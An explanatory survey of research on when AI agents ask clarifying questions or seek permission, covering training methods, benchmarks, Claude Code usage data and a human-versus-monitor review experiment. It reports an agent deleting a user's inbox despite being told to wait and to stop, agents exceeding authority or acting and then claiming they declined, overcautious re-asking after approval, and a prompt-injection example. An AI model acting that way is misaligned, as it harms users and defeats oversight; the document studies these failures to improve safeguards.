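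CLARITI's reward has four equal parts:

- **Non-redundancy:** the report doesn't already contain the answer.
- **Diversity:** the questions differ from each other and from those asked about other reports.
- **Answerability:** the answer appears in the full version of the report.
- **Relevance:** the question seeks a kind of information that matters for fixing bugs.

The order matters because a set of questions that fails one check gets no credit for the later ones. Otherwise, the model could score well on answerability by asking for facts already in the report.

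On 250 incomplete reports, with GPT-5 simulating the user, the results were:

| Questions from | Bugs fixed | Average number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| No one | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| No one, with the full report | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI, which has only 8 billion parameters, asked 41% fewer questions than GPT-5. It led in bugs fixed by only three reports, so the two models are best regarded as equal on that measure. About 26% of CLARITI's questions were about error information, compared with 10% of GPT-5's. Training without the answerability reward reduced the success rate to 24.4%, barely above the rate with no questions asked. Even with that reward, only about 37% of CLARITI's questions had an answer in the full report, about the same share as for GPT-5.

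*SpeakRL* (Acikgoz, Oh et al., 2025) uses a simpler reward with two parts. The model gets one part if it puts its reasoning and its question in the right format, and the other if a judge model rates the question as relevant, clear and specific. On tasks such as booking restaurants and trains, this raised Qwen2.5-7B's success rate from 25.6% to 46.2% and shortened the average conversation from 8.1 turns to 5.8. Training on pairs of successful and failed conversations gave almost the same success rate, 45.7%.

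The training conversations came from the same collection as the test tasks, so these results are weak evidence of performance on unfamiliar tasks. The drop on airline tasks when Deng and colleagues used a judge's ratings is a reason for caution. SpeakRL's reward also doesn't penalize unnecessary questions, and Acikgoz and colleagues warn that in other settings a model could exploit this by asking long or repetitive questions.

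### One training loop from start to finish

To train a model to ask for missing information, researchers need requests for which they know exactly what is missing. Pranav M R and colleagues create them by hiding parts of complete descriptions. Their assistant, based on Qwen3-8B, writes instructions for an image generator. Training works as follows:

1. A language model splits a detailed description of a photograph into separate facts and writes a yes-or-no check for each, such as "Is the car red?"
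2. The system hides between 1 and 15 of the facts, favouring important ones. A language model turns the rest into a short, natural request.
3. The assistant asks one question for each hidden fact, without knowing how many there are. A simulated user who has the full description answers only what the assistant asks.
4. The assistant writes a new description from the request and the answers. A judge model applies the checks, and the reward is the share of hidden facts that the new description contains.
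5. The assistant has 32 separate conversations about each request. The system subtracts the average reward for that request from the reward for each conversation.
6. A training update makes everything the assistant wrote in above-average conversations more likely, including its reasoning, and everything in below-average ones less likely.

Suppose the system hides four facts. If the assistant recovers three of them in one conversation and the average is two, that conversation's reward is 0.75, or 0.25 above average, so the update reinforces the questions it asked there. A fact that the assistant can guess from the request appears in nearly all 32 descriptions. It raises the average reward almost as much as each individual reward, so the assistant gets almost no credit for it.

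Each update uses eight requests, for a total of 256 conversations. Training runs for up to 300 updates, or 76,800 conversations. Having people play the user in all of them would be too expensive.

With a simulated user who answered every question, the trained assistant recovered 78% of the hidden facts, compared with 28% before training. When neither version could ask questions, they recovered 14% and 15%, so the improvement came from asking better questions, not from better guessing. But if allowed to decide when to stop, the trained assistant stopped too early and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less. Training with users who might lose patience didn't help with impatient users at test time.

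### From simulated users to real people

Pranav M R and colleagues then ran a preregistered study in which 76 people tried to recreate photographs. Each participant wrote a request, answered questions for as long as they liked, and received one image at the end. They did this three times with the trained assistant and three times with the untrained one.

The trained assistant gave better results with fewer questions. Participants answered an average of 2.8 questions with it, compared with 4.9 with the untrained assistant, and finished about a minute and a half sooner. The final image's similarity to the original photograph rose by 0.016 with the trained assistant and 0.009 with the untrained one, both small changes on a scale where identical images score 1. The trained assistant's questions and the participants' answers were longer, so participants read and wrote more text overall.

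This is good evidence that assistants can learn from simulated users to ask better questions, and that those questions can also work with people. It is weaker evidence about learning when to ask, because both assistants kept asking until the participant stopped them or they reached 15 questions. Participants could look at the target photograph throughout, whereas many users don't know exactly what they want. The study measured similarity to the photograph, not whether participants were satisfied.

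### Too many questions, too few, and several at once

On a long task, a wrong assumption at the start can waste hours of work, but each question may interrupt someone who expected the agent to work alone. Ambig-SWE, a benchmark of underspecified software tasks, measures whether the agent completes the task. Dai and colleagues point out that such a score makes it hard to tell whether a failed agent misunderstood the request or couldn't do the work.

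*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by starting with tasks that agents do reasonably well on when the instructions are complete. It then removes one or two pieces of information and runs agents several times to see whether the gap matters. The missing information is critical if every attempt fails, and agents can infer it if every attempt succeeds. The benchmark has 285 incomplete tasks, and agents can ask a simulated user questions.

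The table gives results for three models on two of the benchmark's three task collections. A task counts as a success if at least one of three attempts succeeds:

| Model and tasks | Attempts with a question | Success without asking | Success when able to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, tool use | 97% | 42% | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, tool use | 73% | 39% | 71% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, tool use | 50% | 44% | 65% |
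| GPT-5.2, programming | 81% | 69% | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, programming | 11% | 79% | 79% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, programming | 0% | 73% | 72% |

These models are no longer current, but they show how much models can differ in when they ask questions and how much they gain from asking. On the tool-use tasks, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 percentage points from asking, but Claude gained more than twice as much per question. On the programming tasks, Claude rarely asked and gained nothing, while GPT-5.2 asked often and raised its success rate by 22 points. The right number of questions depends on how much an interruption burdens the user, which the benchmark's scores don't include.

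Pu and colleagues used a language model to look for faults in the attempts that included questions. It flagged GPT-5.2 for asking too much in 38% of them and Gemini 3 Flash for asking too little in 31%. Poor wording was the most common fault for every model, mostly because of compound questions, which combine several requests. For example, in the bug-report study, one question from a small version of GPT-5 covered the user's build commands, configuration files, conversion steps and custom scripts. A user may answer only part of such a question, leaving the agent to guess the rest.

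What agents are told about the user also affects how many questions they ask. On the tool-use tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions when the prompt described a supervisor waiting to help, and 124 when it described a busy executive. Asking raised its score for partial progress by 25.6 points with the supervisor and 16.7 with the executive. The extra 142 questions added 8.9 points, or about 0.06 each, while the 124 put to the executive added about 0.13 each. This suggests that the model dropped its less useful questions first.

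Vague wording can be worse than leaving a detail out. Pu and colleagues found that phrases such as "the file" often led agents to make a confident but wrong assumption, whereas agents sometimes noticed when the detail was missing entirely.

### How far to trust simulated users

Nearly all of these results depend on a language model playing the user, and small choices in its instructions can change what the agent learns. If the simulated user volunteers the whole goal in reply to "Can you tell me more?", a vague question gets as much reward as a precise one. Deng and colleagues found that a clarifier could exploit this, so they made their simulated user reveal information only in response to specific, relevant questions. But some real users do volunteer details, and an agent trained with a strict simulator may ask them several narrow questions when one open question would be enough.

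Dai and colleagues compared their simulator with real people on shopping tasks, using three models as the assistant. The assistants identified the right product 40.9% of the time with people and 42.0% with the simulator, in conversations of similar length. The check included only people who knew what they wanted, so it did not cover the vague requests on which the models scored lowest. Changing how the simulated user's intentions developed during a conversation also materially changed the results. The comparison between models is therefore more informative than the exact percentages.

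Hiding parts of a complete specification also creates an unusually well-informed user, because there is always a right answer, the user knows it, and it doesn't change. In the bug-report study, a question counted as answerable only if the full report contained the answer. A real user might be able to find an answer that isn't in the report by running a command, or might not understand a question that the report does answer. Real users also change their minds, contradict themselves and withhold private information.

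In the image study, the simulated user's patience ran out according to a fixed probability formula, regardless of how useful the questions were. But real participants answered fewer questions with the better assistant, perhaps because they stopped once they thought it had enough information. Pranav M R and colleagues suggest that future simulators should make patience depend on how much important information the user still has to give.

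Training on real conversations would avoid these differences, but it would bring back the problem of selective feedback, because the agent would see only the result of the option it chose, whether that was guessing or asking. CLEAT can compare the two only because a simulated conversation can restart from the same point with the same hidden goal. With real users, a designer could check some of the agent's guesses by having it sometimes ask when it would normally guess, though some of those questions would be unnecessary.

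## When agents should ask permission before acting

Even an agent with all the facts it needs may lack the authority to act. Suppose a user needs a hotel for a conference. "Book me a room" lets the agent spend the user's money, while "find me a room" only lets it search. The agent may or may not know the dates, which gives four cases:

| | Dates known | Dates missing |
|---|---|---|
| "Book me a room" | Book it | Ask for the dates, then book |
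| "Find me a room" | Find a room and ask whether to book it | Ask for the dates, find a room, then ask whether to book it |

In the last case the order matters, because the user can't sensibly approve a booking before knowing which nights it covers. If the agent combines the questions and asks "Which nights do you need, and shall I book?", the user may reply "yes", which gives permission but leaves out the dates.

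### The deleted inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, asked an agent to suggest which of her emails to archive or delete. Her instruction, which Willison (2026) reproduces, included the words "don't action until I tell you to". The agent, OpenClaw, started deleting anyway. Yue sent "Do not do that" and, two minutes later, "STOP OPENCLAW", but it kept deleting. She couldn't stop the agent from her phone, so she ran to its host computer and shut it down there. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the agent deleted her entire inbox, while the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) puts the loss at hundreds of emails.

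Yue had used the same workflow on a small test inbox for weeks without trouble. She said the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which an agent compresses the earlier part of a long session to make room, and that the compressed version left out her instruction. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she had also deleted the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files, but told other users she might have missed some.

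The instruction was clear, so better wording would probably not have helped. Compaction doesn't explain why the agent ignored the later messages. Afterwards, the agent wrote that it had violated the instruction and that "It won't happen again", according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*. If that statement exists only in the conversation, the next compaction could remove it too. A safer design would keep the rule outside the model, for example in an email program that rejects deletions until it has a record of the user's approval.

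### How often agents exceed their authority

In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 44 real cases of agents overstepping and developed them into 286 simulated tasks. For each task, they specified in advance what would complete it and which actions would exceed the agent's authority. In one task, the user asks for help with a programming error and lets the agent consult a forum. In one run of this task, the agent found the right fix but also posted sensitive code to the forum from the user's account.

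The simulation did not block the unauthorised action, but agents could always finish the task without it. They could also consult a simulated user, who refused any proposal that went too far. The researchers tested four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, in three software frameworks and at two levels of reasoning effort.

Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs, with rates from 10.5% to 26.6% depending on the model and its set-up. The rate was almost the same, 19.1%, in runs where the agent completed the task. Raising reasoning effort from low to high barely changed the rate, from 19.3% to 19.1%.

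In matched tasks, agents overstepped about as often when it would cause direct harm (17.9%) as when it wouldn't (20.8%). They overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than when someone had planted malicious instructions (17.6%), so defences against attackers can't solve the whole problem.

Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that didn't. This doesn't prove that asking prevents overstepping, because agents may be more likely to ask in tasks where the limits are easier to see.

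The researchers built the tasks around known failures and added pressures that might cause them, so the 19.2% is not an estimate of overstepping in everyday use. It could also understate overstepping in these tasks, since it includes only the unauthorised actions the researchers had listed.

### Reading more than the request requires

An agent can do more than the user asked even when it only reads data. If a user asks for a bank balance, the agent needs one tool, but it might also retrieve the user's transaction history and card details. *OverAct* (Zhang, Wan et al., 2026) tested seven models on 720 requests in areas such as banking, healthcare and email. On average, the models called between 1.18 and 2.39 times as many tools as they needed. The model with the lowest ratio also missed more of the tools it needed than any other model, so its low ratio probably doesn't reflect better judgement.

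The wording of the request made the biggest difference. Models called almost exactly the right number of tools for precise requests, but about 2.7 times as many as necessary for vague ones. Changing the randomness of the models' output had little effect.

Zhang, Wan and colleagues suggest an explanation similar to Chow's rule. If c⁻ is the cost of leaving out a needed tool and c⁺ the cost of an unnecessary call, an agent minimises its expected cost by calling a tool whenever the probability that it is needed exceeds

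c⁺ / (c⁻ + c⁺).

If leaving out a needed tool is nine times as bad as making an unnecessary call, the threshold for calling a tool is a 10% probability that it is needed. A vague request makes more tools plausible, so more of them pass the threshold. The formula fits the results, but the paper does not claim that models calculate this way.

The standard is strict because it counts as excess any tool that the user's literal words don't require. People who reviewed 340 of the extra calls considered 71% unwanted and 12% wanted, and were neutral about the rest. The unwanted share was 93% for precise requests and 64% for vague ones, where an agent more often fetched something the user would have asked for next.

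### Judging an action and carrying it out

Models are more cautious when they judge a proposed action than when they do the task themselves. Pochampally gave ten models scenarios that each included a proposed action, and asked whether to act, ask permission, request a fact or refuse. The same models then carried out 48 of the scenarios with simulated tools. All ten asked the user less often when acting. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%, and for Claude Sonnet 5 from 32.5% to 20.0%. The second test also left out the proposed action and any mention of permission, so it's unclear which difference caused the drop.

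As judges, the models responded most strongly to whether the user had requested the action. When the user asked only for a review of a calendar, for example, they rarely approved moving a meeting. Across paired scenarios, removing the request lowered the models' share of decisions to act by 78 to 100 percentage points. The request mattered less to human annotators, whose votes for acting fell from 81% to 53%.

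The models acted 17 to 63 percentage points less often when the action was made irreversible. These figures are less reliable because about half of the pairs that varied stakes or reversibility also changed something else.

A poor decision rule can still get a high overall score. Pochampally wrote a simple rule that checked for risky words and signs of missing information. It matched the annotators' decisions on 69% of scenarios, a higher rate than eight of the ten models achieved. But when tested on 48 pairs of scenarios, each pair differing in one important feature, the rule changed its decision in only nine.

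### After the user replies

In a separate study, Pochampally gave models from five families a standing policy, such as requiring approval before permanently deleting a document. If the model asked, the simulated user approved the action, denied it or approved a modified version, such as moving the document to the Trash. A program then checked what the model did.

Models almost never acted without required approval, doing so in 2 of 600 trials. None took the denied action in any of 268 conversations. They had more trouble working out what kind of question to ask. A smaller test varied whether the model had permission and whether it had a necessary fact:

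| Condition | Correct responses, strict scoring | Correct responses, lenient scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Permission present | 89.6% | 90.4% |
| Permission absent | 64.8% | 79.6% |
| Fact present | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Fact missing | 62.8% | 78.4% |

Scoring was hardest when the agent lacked both permission and a fact it needed. Many responses mentioned the missing fact inside a permission request, and accuracy could range from 29.6% to 100% depending on how one counts them. The lenient score accepts a question that asks for both permission and the fact as a correct request for information.

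Some models asked again after the user had approved. In tasks such as sending a message, GPT-5.6, Gemini and Qwen always went ahead, but Claude asked again in 5 of 15 conversations and GPT-OSS in 9 of 15. In an earlier version of this test, nearly every conversation ended with another question. The prompts had left out the text of the message, so the models still didn't have it after the user approved. Most of the repeated questions disappeared once the prompts included the text.

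The form of the question also affects whether an agent acts on an approval. In the tool tasks, Pochampally answered every question with "Yes, go ahead with that action." The models acted after 117 of 120 simple permission requests (97.5%), but after only 75% of questions that mixed permission with a request for information and 33% of questions about timing.

### Acting first and declining afterwards

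An agent that asks about everything never oversteps, but it's not much use. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests for excessive and insufficient caution together. Its benchmark has 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments with working tools. The agent should act in one task of each pair, while a single change in the other means it should refuse or ask. For example, a document's own record might list it as the 2024 version while an official registry lists it as the 2025 version.

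An agent passes a pair only if it handles both versions correctly. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that chooses between the two at random scores at most 25%. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of 17 models with 59.5%, just ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.4%. Gemini was right more often when it should have acted (90.5% against 76.5%), and Claude was right more often when it shouldn't have (79.0% against 65.4%). Newer models have since replaced both. On average, the 17 models were right 80.6% of the time when they should have acted and 59.1% when they shouldn't have.

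Tasks that change something are scored on the record of tool calls as well as the agent's final message. This catches agents that act and then say they declined to. It happened in 2.6% of the runs where the agent should have held back, and in about 10% of GPT-5.1's runs on tasks that involved a change. In one task, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. A user who read only the message might not realise that the original booking was gone.

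Models were no more careful when a task involved changing something. They held back correctly in 58.5% of those cases, compared with 61.8% when the task only required a report. Pochampally found that irreversibility made models more cautious, which seems to conflict with this result, but those models were judging an action someone else had proposed. The benchmark also covers missing facts and broken tools, so it measures general restraint, not just respect for permission.

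### Comparing the remedies

Clear rules give the best results. When Pochampally gave three models written rules that settled each case, their accuracy, averaged over cases where they should act and cases where they should ask, ranged from 97.3% to 100%. One rule allowed the agent to reschedule a meeting if every attendee was an employee, unless the meeting was in a protected time slot. All six errors were unnecessary questions. But these tests were short and the rule stayed in the model's context, whereas Yue's rule failed because it dropped out of the context.

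In the OverAct tests, an exact list of permitted tools reduced the average ratio of tools called to tools needed from about 1.7 to 0.96, and models still called 95% of the tools they needed. Writing such a list requires knowing in advance which tools each request needs. When the list included extra tools, unnecessary calls rose roughly in proportion to their number.

General prompts were less effective. Prompting models to restate what the user wanted left the ratio at 1.74. Prompting them to ask for clarification lowered it to 1.09, but they then called only 74% of the needed tools. That result is partly an artefact of the benchmark, which ends when the agent asks and never gives it an answer to act on. Two other prompts, about limiting scope and data access, gave ratios of 1.18 and 1.42.

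Zhang, Wan and colleagues also had models check their own plans before acting. They tested this on four models with the less precise requests:

| Check before acting | Tools called per tool needed | Share of needed tools called |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.28 | 94% |
| Justify each call | 2.42 | 96% |
| Remove unjustified calls | 1.74 | 91% |
| Justify, then remove | 1.68 | 89% |

Asking models only to justify their calls made the problem slightly worse, because they found a reason for nearly everything. Most of the benefit came from explicitly removing calls, though this also removed some that the task needed.

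None of these studies trained a model to respect permission, although Liu and colleagues call for such training. General improvements in models are not a reliable substitute. Later Claude models were 13 percentage points better at holding back than earlier ones, and later Gemini models were 22 points better, but later GPT-5 and DeepSeek models became better at acting and worse at holding back.

Training that rewards information gain might discourage permission requests. If an agent is almost certain the user will say yes, the answer reveals almost nothing, so asking earns almost no reward.

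A designer could instead require approval for any action that can't be undone. None of these studies tested such a rule directly, but ordinary software could enforce it even if the model has lost the user's instructions. The designer would label each tool in advance, much as Liu and colleagues distinguish read-only tools from tools that change something, and the software would block an unapproved bank transfer or permanent deletion.

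A rule that agents must ask permission before irreversible actions would miss unauthorised actions that are easy to undo, such as archiving emails when the user asked only for suggestions. Reading private data changes nothing, so a label based on whether an action changes anything would miss that too. The rule would also produce needless requests, because sending an email is irreversible even when the user has dictated it and told the agent to send it. An exception for actions the user has specifically requested would avoid most of these requests, but the software would then need a reliable record of what the user requested.

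## How often deployed agents ask and how people answer

A needless permission request takes a user's time and may make them less careful with the next one. Benchmarks of agents' requests can't measure this loss of care because they use simulated users, which don't tire. Much of the evidence from real use comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Until August 2026, the software asked for approval by default before the agent ran a command or changed a file. The underlying Claude model can also stop on its own to ask a question.

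### When Claude Code stops

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined about 500,000 Claude Code sessions. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. Users also interrupted it more often as tasks got harder, but the frequency of its questions rose faster.

The agent most often stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%). It also stopped to gather diagnostic information or test results (21%), clarify a vague request (13%), ask for passwords or other access (12%) or get approval for an action (11%). Users most often interrupted to supply technical context or a correction (32%), or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Claude itself sorted the reasons into these groups, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from checking the underlying conversations by hand.

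Anthropic warns that the agent may be stopping at the wrong moments and asking unnecessary questions, and that product features may influence when it stops. Because of selective feedback, usage records can't establish whether the agent stops at the right moments. Harder tasks may also give it more occasions to ask, so it could ask more questions on them even if it chose its moments badly.

Users change how they supervise the agent as they gain experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns that users interrupted rose from 5% to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary.

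That is plausible, but experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. People who complete 750 sessions within a few months may have worked differently from the start. The interruption rate also doesn't measure whether users step in before the damage is done, or whether the agent stops when they do, which Summer Yue's agent did not.

### Agents waiting for people

Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. But employees now have far more agent work to supervise. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026, agents in interactive sessions were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. They call human attention the bottleneck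 on agents' output.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that agents in the same study spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for human input. The figure doesn't measure how often agents ask, since an agent can also wait because it has finished and has no further instructions.

It is also unclear how much the waiting matters. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy is important to the business. Leaving an agent idle may do little harm, while interrupting an engineer can make them lose their train of thought. Waiting does more harm when a deadline depends on the task or, as in the queue models, when one delayed answer holds up others.

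People could use their attention better if they knew which requests were urgent. One Anthropic engineer quoted by Hochstein complained that agents ask for trivial help as urgently as they would in an emergency. Horvitz's LookOut rule addressed part of this problem in 1999 by raising the threshold for acting when the user was busy. Some Anthropic employees now use an agent to sort other agents' requests.

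Checking everything afterwards isn't a practical alternative. At 250 words a minute, reading a week of agent output would take an employee 12 hours in marketing and communications, 43 in finance and accounting, and 424 in engineering and research, which is more than the 168 hours in a week. An engineer who monitors agents instead of approving each action therefore still has to choose what to look at.

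### Approving by habit

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of requests for single actions but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. Anthropic takes the first figure as a sign that many people click without reading. The approval rate alone is weak evidence of this, because if one request in a hundred were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99% of requests.

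Comparing how users respond to plans and to requests for single actions is more informative, though the two decisions differ. A user may reject a harmless plan because they prefer another approach. A plan also describes the work in terms the user cares about, whereas a single command may be hard to interpret without knowing what came before it. Developers also have to answer dozens or hundreds of requests for single actions every day, often in the middle of other work.

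Many users avoid permission requests. By June 2026, about 48% of people who used Claude Code from the command line had written rules that let the agent run almost any command without asking. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. If a designer makes an agent ask about everything, users may therefore stop it from asking at all.

### One dangerous command per tester

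To measure how well people review permission requests, Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

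The researchers gave the same commands to auto mode, an automated check in which a separate model reviews the agent's actions. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, this model sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't persuade it to approve an action. When the check blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software returns to manual approval.

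Testers caught 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6%), and the automated check blocked 937 (89%). The check blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers rejected only six that the check had allowed. The other entries in this table follow from those figures:

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
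| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Stopping every command that either the tester or the check rejected would have raised the number stopped from 937 to 943, or from 89.0% to 89.6%. Testers caught about 15% of the commands that the check blocked, but only 5% of those it missed. As with the Serengeti photographs, people did worst on the cases where the automated system needed help. They might do better if they saw only a few difficult requests instead of every request.

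Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other requests. The check's rate stayed the same. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Fatigue may explain the drop, but the testers who had already answered 50 requests may also have been quicker or less careful from the beginning.

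The testers had no code of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than at work, but knowing that someone was evaluating them may have made them more careful. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells Claude Code and used the experiment to support a new default that lets agents work longer without interruption. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large for moderate biases to reverse, but neither figure is a reliable estimate for people working on their own systems.

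The 89% also covers only dangerous commands. A check that blocked every command would score 100% but be useless. In Anthropic's tests, an earlier version of the check blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from employees' sessions and missed 17% of the dangerous actions that agents had attempted in real sessions. The 17% is based on only 52 dangerous actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

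Evidence from real sessions is consistent with the experiment. Among sessions from May and June 2026 that a safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. These rates cover only flagged sessions, so they don't represent ordinary use. Users also chose their mode, so the two groups may have had different kinds of tasks.

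### Asking about fewer actions

If people become less careful as requests accumulate, an agent might catch more dangerous actions by asking less often. The experiment's figures can illustrate this. Suppose a user who has already answered more than 50 requests catches 5% of dangerous actions, and that asking only about selected actions would keep the user at the early rate of 17%. If the selection includes a share s of the dangerous actions and the rest run without review, the user catches 0.17 × s of them. Asking selectively is then better when

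0.17 × s > 0.05, or s > 5/17 ≈ 29%.

A user who has to review every action catches five of 100 dangerous ones. If the agent asks only about a selection of actions that includes half of the dangerous ones, the user catches 8.5 on average. If the selection includes only a fifth of them, the user catches 3.4, and asking about everything would have been better.

This is only an illustration, because the experiment didn't test whether the catch rate would stay at 17% with fewer requests. The break-even point also depends on session length, and the case for asking less is strongest in long sessions. Across all testers, the catch rate was 13.6%, so the selection would have to include 80% of the dangerous actions to break even.

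A user who catches 17% of dangerous actions would miss 83 out of 100, even if the software selected exactly those 100 to ask about. How the software handles suspicious actions can matter more than how it selects them. Suppose an automated check flags 89 of the 100. If the software asks the user about each one, the user stops only about 15, while blocking them all stops 89. People would probably look harder at requests that came with a warning, but they would have to catch all 89 to match blocking.

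### Screens that show what an action would do

A person can also miss a dangerous action because the request doesn't contain the information needed to recognise it. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Malicious instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient, and the request doesn't show what the file contains.

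Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers review an agent's requests on one of four screens, with 20 people per screen. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them about requests that broke the user's rules:

| What the screen displayed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
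| The details, the user's rules and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The last screen repeated the user's rule and combined the relevant steps into one statement, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. It linked the statement to the recorded events but left the user to decide whether the action broke the rule.

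Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, and the benefit of organising it is less certain. After statistical adjustment, the last screen reduced unsafe approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval ranged from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either screen.

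Even with the short description, these volunteers refused 45% of unsafe requests, compared with 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment. The participants and tasks differed, but a likely reason for the gap is that half of the requests these volunteers saw were unsafe, so they had cause to look for problems. Hossain and colleagues expect habit to become the main danger when violations are rare.

Needless refusals also matter more when violations are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are unsafe and people behave as they did in the study. Compared with the short description, the more informative last screen would prevent about three unsafe approvals and add about 58 refusals of safe requests, or roughly 19 for each unsafe approval prevented. That could be worthwhile for bank transfers but not for changes to a draft. The last screen also doubles the time per decision, from 27 minutes a day to 55 for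 someone who reviews 100 requests. Reviewing only 20 selected requests would take 11 minutes, so this screen is more practical for an agent that asks less often.

### When to keep human approval

The cost comparison behind deferral also applies to an inattentive reviewer. Let d be the probability that an action is dangerous, E the harm it would cause, c the reviewer's chance of catching it and R the cost of asking. Ignoring safe actions that the reviewer wrongly refuses, asking is worthwhile when

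c × d × E > R.

If the harm from a dangerous action is 1,000 times the burden of asking, a reviewer who catches 5% of dangerous actions is worth consulting only when the action has more than a 2% chance of being dangerous. At a catch rate of 17%, the threshold is about 0.6%. If the harm is 100,000 times the burden of asking, even the 5% reviewer is worth consulting above a 0.02% chance. High stakes can therefore justify asking people who miss most problems, although an automated check that runs first leaves fewer problems for them to catch.

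Automated checks can also be wrong about consent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change without agreeing to let it overwrite the project's shared history. The check has to infer consent from earlier messages, whereas the user can give or refuse it directly.

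Anthropic recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production systems, which customers and other staff depend on. It says the automated check does not replace careful human review of such systems. This advice is somewhat more credible because the company benefits when its agents run with fewer interruptions. But it assumes that users will review carefully, and the experiment casts doubt on whether people who answer requests all day can do that.

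If agents had to ask for approval only before irreversible actions, people might get few enough requests to read each one. When Anthropic analysed nearly a million actions by agents that other companies and developers had built on its models, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. At that rate, a user whose agent takes 200 actions a day would see one or two requests. The 0.8% estimate relies on Claude's classification of individual actions, and the share could be much higher in work such as sales or banking. The February study advises against requiring people to approve every action, because this creates friction without necessarily making agents safer.

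People can also decide cases that an automated check can't. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks where each file's contents came from and reports "unknown" when the records are incomplete. When the monitor blocked actions automatically, one agent carried out an unsafe action in 6 of 120 runs, down from 52, and completed 100 legitimate tasks, down from 104. When some records were missing and the monitor blocked every unknown case, the agent completed only 76.7% of legitimate tasks. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending those cases to a person instead, with a note of what evidence is missing.

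## How far the regret guarantees apply to practical systems

A regret guarantee limits how much worse an agent does than the mentor it can ask. In Anthropic's experiment, testers approved about 86% of the dangerous commands they saw, so an agent could match reviewers like these and still be unsafe. How useful the theory is in practice depends on who gives the help and whether real systems meet the assumptions behind the proofs. Regret guarantees also differ from two others that designers might mistake for them, namely the consistency of a trained deferral rule and conformal coverage.

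### Three kinds of guarantee

| | Regret against a mentor | Consistency of a deferral rule | Conformal coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it limits | How much worse the agent does than the mentor, including while it learns | How far the trained rule falls short of the best possible rule | How often the set of options leaves out the right one |
| Period | The whole run | None, because it describes the limit of perfect training | One new case, averaged over possible cases |
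| Main assumptions | A fixed mentor with a learnable policy, whose answers carry over to similar inputs | Unlimited data, a flexible enough model, and the same experts as in training | New cases from the same source as the calibration cases |
| Limit on questions | Fewer per step as runs get longer | None | None |

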